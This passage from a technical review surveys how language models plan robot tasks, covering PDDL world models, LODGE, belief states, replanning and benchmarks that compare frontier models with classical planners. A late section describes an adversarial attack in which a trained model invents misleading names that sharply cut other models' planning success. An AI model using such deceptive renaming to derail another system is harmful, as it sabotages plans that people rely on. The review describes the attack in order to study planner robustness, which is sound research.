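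| Error | Correct preconditions covered | Planner finds a plan | Planner's plan works | Model accepts the correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| put-in lacks the open door | 6 of 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| grab also needs a closed door | 7 of 7 | No | No plan to test | No |
| Starting state has the door open | 7 of 7 | Yes | No | No |

No single column is enough to identify the error. Running the planner's plans in the environment and checking known good plans in the model would together detect all three errors.

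### Learning the rules by acting

A robot with a simulator can also correct its action model by trying out actions. In LODGE, a language model writes a small domain for the task and proposes a plan. Before each action, the program checks in the simulator whether the predicted preconditions hold. It then runs the action and compares the observed changes with the predicted effects. If they differ, the program uses a language model to determine whether the fault lies in the action's definition or in the skill chosen to carry it out, then revises that part. LODGE allows up to 20 rounds of replanning.

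In the kitchen, the faulty domain predicts that put-in(cup, dishwasher) will succeed with the door closed, but the action fails in the simulator. The failure reveals an error but not the missing precondition, which could be any fact that was false at the time, so the program might wrongly infer that the action needs an empty hand. A success is more informative because every precondition must have been true when the action worked. If put-in later succeeds in the state {holding(cup), is-open(dishwasher)}, only those two facts can be preconditions. A real scene may contain hundreds of facts, so one success would leave many candidates, and LODGE relies on the language model's common sense to choose among them.

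On household tasks, again without human feedback on the rules, GPT-4.1-mini's domains averaged 7.3 errors in preconditions and 1.3 in effects with Guan and colleagues' method, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 with LODGE. Kienle and colleagues counted only errors in the actions needed for each task.

The better domains did not always lead to more successful plans. LODGE solved 20 of 21 logistics tasks, compared with 17 for a language model that received the simulator's feedback but learned no domain. On household tasks, both solved 13 of 24. The robot can also reuse a learned domain, which reduced the number of replanning rounds on later tasks.

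Classical planners can make flaws in a domain file more harmful, because a search for a short plan readily finds shortcuts that exist only in the file. In one comparison on the logistics tasks, LODGE solved 20 of 21 when GPT-4.1-mini proposed plans on its own, but only 15 when the model was also given plans from a classical planner. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the planner's suggestions raised the number solved from 1 to 7 in the version that also received a description of the domain.

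LODGE can verify only facts that the simulator can test. If the language model introduces a new one, such as whether a cup is ready to load, nothing checks it. Simple robot skills can also hide mistakes because they run in almost any state. A gripper will close even with nothing between its fingers, so the absence of an error does not mean the robot is holding the cup. The program also has to compare the skill's expected effects with its actual effects.

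Some planners work without a written action model. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) uses a simulator to generate possible next states and a vision-language model to turn images into facts. It then searches for a sequence of states that leads to the goal. This avoids errors in written preconditions, but the plan is only as reliable as the simulator and the vision-language model.

### Planning for several possible states

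When a robot is unsure about the starting state, it can keep a set B of all the states that fit its observations. An action is then safe only if it is applicable in every one of them:

A(B) = ⋂ A(s), taken over all states s in B

Suppose the robot can't tell whether the dishwasher is open. It can open the door only if the door is closed, and it can put the cup in only if the door is open. The only safe first action is to grab the cup, and the only safe second action is to put it down again. No fixed plan is certain to work, so the robot has to look at the door before committing to one. Keeping both states in B at least shows that the robot needs to look, whereas a planner that assumed one state would act on a guess.

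The drawback is that the program would have to update every possible state after each action, and ten independent uncertain facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states.

A shorter way to describe a belief is to give each fact its own probability. Azirar and colleagues define beliefs this way and require the goal to hold with at least a chosen probability. But separate probabilities cannot express how facts depend on each other. If is-open(dishwasher) and is-closed(dishwasher) each have a probability of 0.5, those numbers don't show that exactly one of them is true.

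The household systems do not yet use any of this. Azirar and colleagues set every probability to zero or one in their experiments and leave belief tracking to future work. Albinhassan and colleagues' planner uses a single estimated state, and Yidou-Weng and colleagues suggest tracking several automaton states as an extension of Meta-Ctrl. It is therefore unknown how much this would help or whether it would be fast enough.

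### Relaxing the rules when no plan exists

If the planner reports that a reasonable task is impossible, the world model may contain a rule that is too strict. Meta-Ctrl then drops all its rules about preconditions and goals, which lets it produce a plan but guarantees only that the plan has the correct form. A more careful program could drop one precondition at a time until it finds a plan.

This does not identify the mistaken rule. In the kitchen where grab(cup) wrongly requires a closed door, the file has eight preconditions, and dropping any one of four makes the goal reachable:

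| Dropped precondition | Resulting plan | Works in the real kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| grab needs a closed door | open, grab, put in | Yes |
| open needs an empty hand | grab, open, put in | No |
| put-in needs an open door | grab, put in | No |
| put-in needs the cup in the hand | open, put in | No |

A program that preferred the shortest plan would choose one of the last two. Even dropping the right precondition might be a mistake if the engineer added it for a good reason, such as a child who plays near the open door. The program should therefore show the user which rule blocks the plan and let the user decide, at least when a wrong choice could cause damage.

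### Replanning after a failed action

A robot can also carry out its plan, notice when an action fails, and plan again from where it is. Suppose it grabs the cup but fails to put it in the dishwasher. If it failed because the starting state was wrong, the robot can look again, record the door as closed, and make a new plan to put the cup down, open the door, grab the cup again and put it in.

If the action failed because the model lacks a precondition, updating the state does not help. The model still permits putting the cup through a closed door, so the planner will return that action every time. To prevent this, the program has to change the action model, as LODGE does, or at least block the failed action.

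Language models that choose their own actions also struggle to recover from failed ones. In Albinhassan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-27B, choosing actions directly, had at least one failed action in 29% of VirtualHome tasks and 75% of ALFWorld tasks. It went on to complete 38% of those VirtualHome tasks and 26% of those ALFWorld tasks. The 4B model completed only 5% and 1%. Neither policy had an explicit world model to repair, so these figures do not measure how well a planner would recover.

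Replanning also depends on the failure being harmless. The robot can try again if it bumps the cup against the door, but not if the cup breaks. Failures in a simulator do no damage, so LODGE tests its plans in one before the robot moves.

### Quantities, other people and preferences

Some constraints are hard to express in these world models, even for an expert who knows all the facts. Yidou-Weng and colleagues point out that their automata cannot handle arbitrary arithmetic on continuous quantities. An automaton can enforce a limit of 12 cups by counting them, but it cannot enforce a rule about how far the robot may tilt a cup given how full it is. Extended versions of PDDL allow numbers, but a planner still needs a separate motion planner to check whether the arm can reach the back of the dishwasher.

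Other people can make a plan fail because basic PDDL assumes that nothing changes unless the robot acts. If someone closes the dishwasher while the robot is fetching the cup, the plan fails even though the action model and the starting state were correct. The robot can guard against this by rechecking each action's preconditions just before acting, if it can observe the relevant facts. Planning around what a person is likely to do next is harder, and the household tests provide little evidence about it. For example, WAH-NL is derived from a benchmark on collaboration between people and AI, but Meta-Ctrl's tests on it used only single-agent tasks.

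A plan can follow every rule in the world model and reach its goal, yet still include actions that few people would choose. Guan and colleagues found that the classical planner sometimes moved a knife out of the way by putting it on a toaster. Plans from GPT-4 rarely included such actions.

They also specified an order, such as bringing a fork first and then a plate. A goal that describes only the final state cannot express this, because the fork and the plate end up in the same places either way. All of GPT-4's plans followed the requested order, although some were impossible to carry out. An engineer could make the classical planner do the same by adding a fact that records when the fork has been delivered and making it a precondition for delivering the plate. This works for a preference that the user states in advance, but not for a problem that nobody anticipates, such as the robot putting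 a knife in a toaster.

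## How unconstrained frontier models now plan

Much of the case for masks, plan checkers and classical planners rested on findings from 2022 to 2024 that language models could not plan reliably on their own. The strongest models have since matched classical planners on some tests, yet other studies from 2026 still report poor planning. The studies disagree largely because they tested different models.

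### What PlanBench found

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on the kinds of puzzle used in the International Planning Competition, a recurring contest between planning programs. Each prompt explained the rules in English and gave a solved example. On the 600 Blocksworld problems, a version of GPT-3 wrote a successful plan for 6.8% and GPT-4 for 34.3%. GPT-4 also struggled with the simpler task of predicting the final state that a valid plan would produce from a given state, and was correct only 31.8% of the time.

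The benchmark also includes disguised versions, such as Mystery Blocksworld, that use misleading or random names. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, so a language model that does much worse on these versions must be relying on the meanings of the usual names.

By September 2024, the best model without built-in reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no model of this kind reached 5% on the disguised ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the meaning of each disguised name, its score rose only to 10%. The early reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, and it correctly labeled only 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o.

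### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, so that models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Some Blocksworld tasks had as many as 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps, far beyond PlanBench's five blocks and 16 steps.

Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It then wrote a complete plan without tools, and VAL checked the plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per task. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023.

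The table shows how many of each domain's 45 tasks each system solved. For the "scrambled" columns, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
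| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu with ordinary names and three fewer with scrambled names. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the names were scrambled. Even so, OpenAI's models had improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with scrambled names.

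Gemini's lead depends on the choice of domains. It did best where plans repeat a simple pattern, as in Childsnack and Spanner, but solved only about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu. Classical planners also differ in their strengths, so running all three that Corrêa and colleagues tested, each with its full time limit, would have solved at least 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of their rules, even with the names scrambled. It never recognized the other four domains. Yet it solved only seven fewer tasks with scrambled names in each group of four, so memory of familiar puzzles cannot explain most of its success.

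The planners need far less computing power than the language models. They ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single scrambled task. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners.

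They counted any successful plan, whatever its length, and note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest plan. Gemini also failed on 115 of the 360 tasks with ordinary names, and identifying its valid plans required a program like VAL.

### Plans that always succeed but take too many steps

*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, October 2026) tested newer models on four-by-four boards with numbered tiles, one empty cell and up to three fixed obstacles. Each move slides a neighboring tile into the empty cell. Each prompt gave the model the starting board and the goal, and the model had to write every move in one response, without tools or feedback.

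Cheng and Ling scored each model by multiplying three factors:

score = R × Q × E

R is the share of plans that are valid, and Q is the share of valid plans that reach the goal. E is the length of the shortest solution divided by the length of the model's plan, averaged over the successful plans. Two models with the same success rate can therefore get different scores. The table covers 960 plans per model, for boards whose shortest solutions take 10 to 40 moves.

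| Model | Valid plans (R) | Valid plans that reach the goal (Q) | Successful plans | Average extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 84.2% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 19.1 |
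| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 19.8 |

On 80 harder boards, which need 50 or 60 moves, the three strongest models still succeeded every time but averaged 71 to 99 extra moves. Haiku 4.5's success rate fell to 11.7%.

A state-dependent mask would have had nothing to correct in the strongest models' 3,600 plans, which were all valid. It would have helped Haiku 4.5 only a little, because just 33 of its 422 failures on the main set of boards involved an illegal move. The other 389 were valid plans that ended in the wrong arrangement. Haiku needs a better way to choose among legal moves, which search or lookahead can provide.

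These boards are easier than sliding puzzles in general. Cheng and Ling needed to know each shortest solution for certain, so they chose boards that can be solved with every move bringing a tile closer to its place. On many other boards, the player must first move some tiles away from their places.

### Reading the state from images

Gemini and Astra received the complete state as text in these tests, but a robot usually has to work it out from camera images. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,500 planning episodes of five kinds of visual puzzle, such as rotating sections of pipe until they all connect to a source. The model chose one action at a time and saw a new image after each. GPT-6 Astra solved 49.8% of the episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had outperformed the classical planners on text, solved 4.2%. The puzzles also differ from the text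 problems, so the gap between Gemini's two results is not due to images alone. People scored at least 83% on every kind of task in an earlier version of the benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra can also control robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested it on 12 sets of simulated tasks, mostly after letting it study recorded demonstrations. With up to ten times the usual number of steps, it succeeded in 81.9% of episodes on one set of manipulation tasks and 87.3% on another. However, the paper reports that the model often could not tell whether an action had physically worked, and lost track of progress in long tasks. In a household test, it left a refrigerator open. Safety and mechanical limits would make it hard for real robots to use extra steps to correct mistakes.

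*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes an ordering error much like the early grab in the kitchen. Asked to put a bowl in the top drawer, GPT-6 Astra opened the drawer first, and the open drawer blocked its access to the bowl. A formal world model would prevent this only if someone had included a rule that an open drawer can block access to nearby objects.

### Recent tests of older and smaller models

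Two other studies from 2026 reach more pessimistic conclusions, but neither tested a frontier model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described 50 tasks in ordinary English and used a hidden PDDL model to judge every action. GPT-4o did best on the 40 solvable tasks, solving 77.5% when it reasoned in writing and then wrote a complete plan. It solved 40% when it acted one step at a time. The drop came from the way the agents worked and not from the environment, because an agent could read the whole task with four queries, write a complete plan and then carry it out.

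The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without built-in reasoning because the prompting techniques they wanted to test were designed for such models. GPT-4.1, a newer model of the same kind, solved only 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, so the choice of models probably explains most of the disagreement about writing plans.

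It may not explain why the agents rarely checked the state before acting and rarely recognized impossible tasks. Neither Corrêa and colleagues nor Cheng and Ling tested these abilities, so their results don't show whether frontier models have improved at them.

The second study, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark that divides planning into eight kinds of question. Some concern a single step, such as which actions are applicable in a given state. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as which facts can ever become true. In the kitchen example, no action closes the dishwasher, so once the robot opens the door, is-closed(dishwasher) can never become true again.

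To find out whether these questions depend on one ability or several, Huang and colleagues used a statistical method from educational testing. In the version that fitted best, a model answers correctly with probability

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. The first ability mainly affects questions about applicable actions, the next state and whether a plan works. It improved with model size and written reasoning. The second mainly affects questions about reachability and about facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. It hardly improved at all.

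Huang and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, verified list of reachable facts, which raised its accuracy on one kind of reachability question from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to produce the list itself by writing a program, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly. These results support giving smaller models an explicit simulator.

The study tested Qwen, Gemma and Granite models with at most 27 billion parameters, so its finding that scale hardly helps reachability may not hold for frontier models. Sokoban involves reachability because a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, fewer than any of the three classical planners, which weakly suggests that some of the difficulty remains for frontier models.

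### Names chosen to mislead

Random strings give a model no information, but other names can mislead it. Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B to invent misleading names for actions, facts and objects in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*. A larger model tried to plan with each set of names, and Llama received a reward when the plan failed. The rules stayed the same, and a symbolic solver confirmed that every renamed task was still solvable.

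The names were tested on DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, in Blocksworld and two simple Minigrid tasks: unlocking a door and going to an object. The last column of the table gives results when the model had up to three attempts, with feedback from a checker after each failure.

| Task and model | Ordinary names | Random words | Trained misleading names | Misleading names, with feedback |
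|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% | 27% |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% | 32% |
| Go to an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% | 74% |
| Go to an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% | 76% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% | 76% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% | 44% |

Adding a solver did not always protect against misleading names. In LLMFP, a language model turns the task into an optimization problem and writes code for a solver to run. On the door task with DeepSeek-R1, LLMFP's success rate fell from 98% to 3%. The solver ignores names, but the language model has to read them to write the problem. A classical planner is unaffected by misleading names only if it receives PDDL that someone has already written correctly.

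DeepSeek-R1 could usually work out what the misleading names meant when Obadinma and Zhu asked it to, and it planned well after they put its translations into the task. A program could therefore prompt the model to translate the names before planning, though Obadinma and Zhu did not test this as a defense.

The choice of models explains only part of the disagreement with Corrêa and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 was also weak in Corrêa and colleagues' scrambling test, where it fell from 157 solved tasks to 93, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14. But Obadinma and Zhu also used names designed to mislead the model, which is a stronger attack than random strings. They did not test this attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro or any newer frontier model, so those models might also fail on it.

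In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) ran a gradual version of the renaming test on Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without built-in reasoning. They replaced more and more of the names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones, and success fell from 67.5% to 40%. They attribute the whole drop to malformed and inapplicable actions, both of which a state-dependent mask can block.

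### What constraints still add

Each of the three best models in the sliding-puzzle test wrote 1,200 plans without a failure. If the plans were independent, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.25%, at 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.1%, a robot that made ten plans a day would carry out a failed plan about once every 100 days, which may be acceptable for sorting laundry but not for handling medicines. A mask, a plan checker or a classical planner can rule out invalid plans entirely, insofar as the world model is right.

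Constraints can also make small models useful, as Meta-Ctrl did for Llama 3 8B, and a model of that size can run on a robot's onboard hardware. The weaker models in the sliding-puzzle test still need constraints, although most of their failures call for guidance towards the goal instead.

If a task already has a PDDL description, it makes sense to try a classical planner first, since it needs much less compute, and to use a frontier model only if the planner runs out of time.

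Masks and planners also offer some protection when names mislead. A state-dependent mask calculates the applicable actions from the rules, so the plan stays valid whatever the actions are called. Misleading names could still affect which applicable action the model chooses, and the plan might never reach the goal. An attacker might choose deceptive names on purpose, and old software often has tools whose names no longer describe what they do.

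### Whether checking the plan is enough

A strong model arguably needs only a plan checker. A developer who has the world model required for a state-dependent mask can use it to check finished plans instead. If 98% of a model's plans succeed and attempts are independent, retrying until a plan passes takes about 1.02 attempts on average. This approach also works with closed models. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL in much this way, discarding any plan that failed.

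Checking also works for actions that no program can list in advance. Li and Kingsford (2026), in *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, had language models plan how to mix liquids by pouring them between vessels. A pour can be any amount up to what the vessel holds, so a mask built from a finite list of actions cannot cover every pour, and the model has to calculate the right amount. Their checker calculates the volume and composition of each vessel's contents after every pour, then tests whether the final mixture is within 0.05 liters of the target.

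This argument seems right for a frontier model that writes a complete plan before execution begins. The case for a mask is stronger when the model is small, when each retry is slow or expensive, or when the model's first plans often contain inapplicable actions. An agent that acts while it is still planning needs a check before every action, because checking only the complete plan would be too late to prevent harm.

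Even so, a checker would have left a robot with no plan for the 115 tasks that Gemini did not solve. On the harder sliding puzzles, the checker would have accepted all of Astra's solutions, which averaged about 126 moves when 55 would have been enough.
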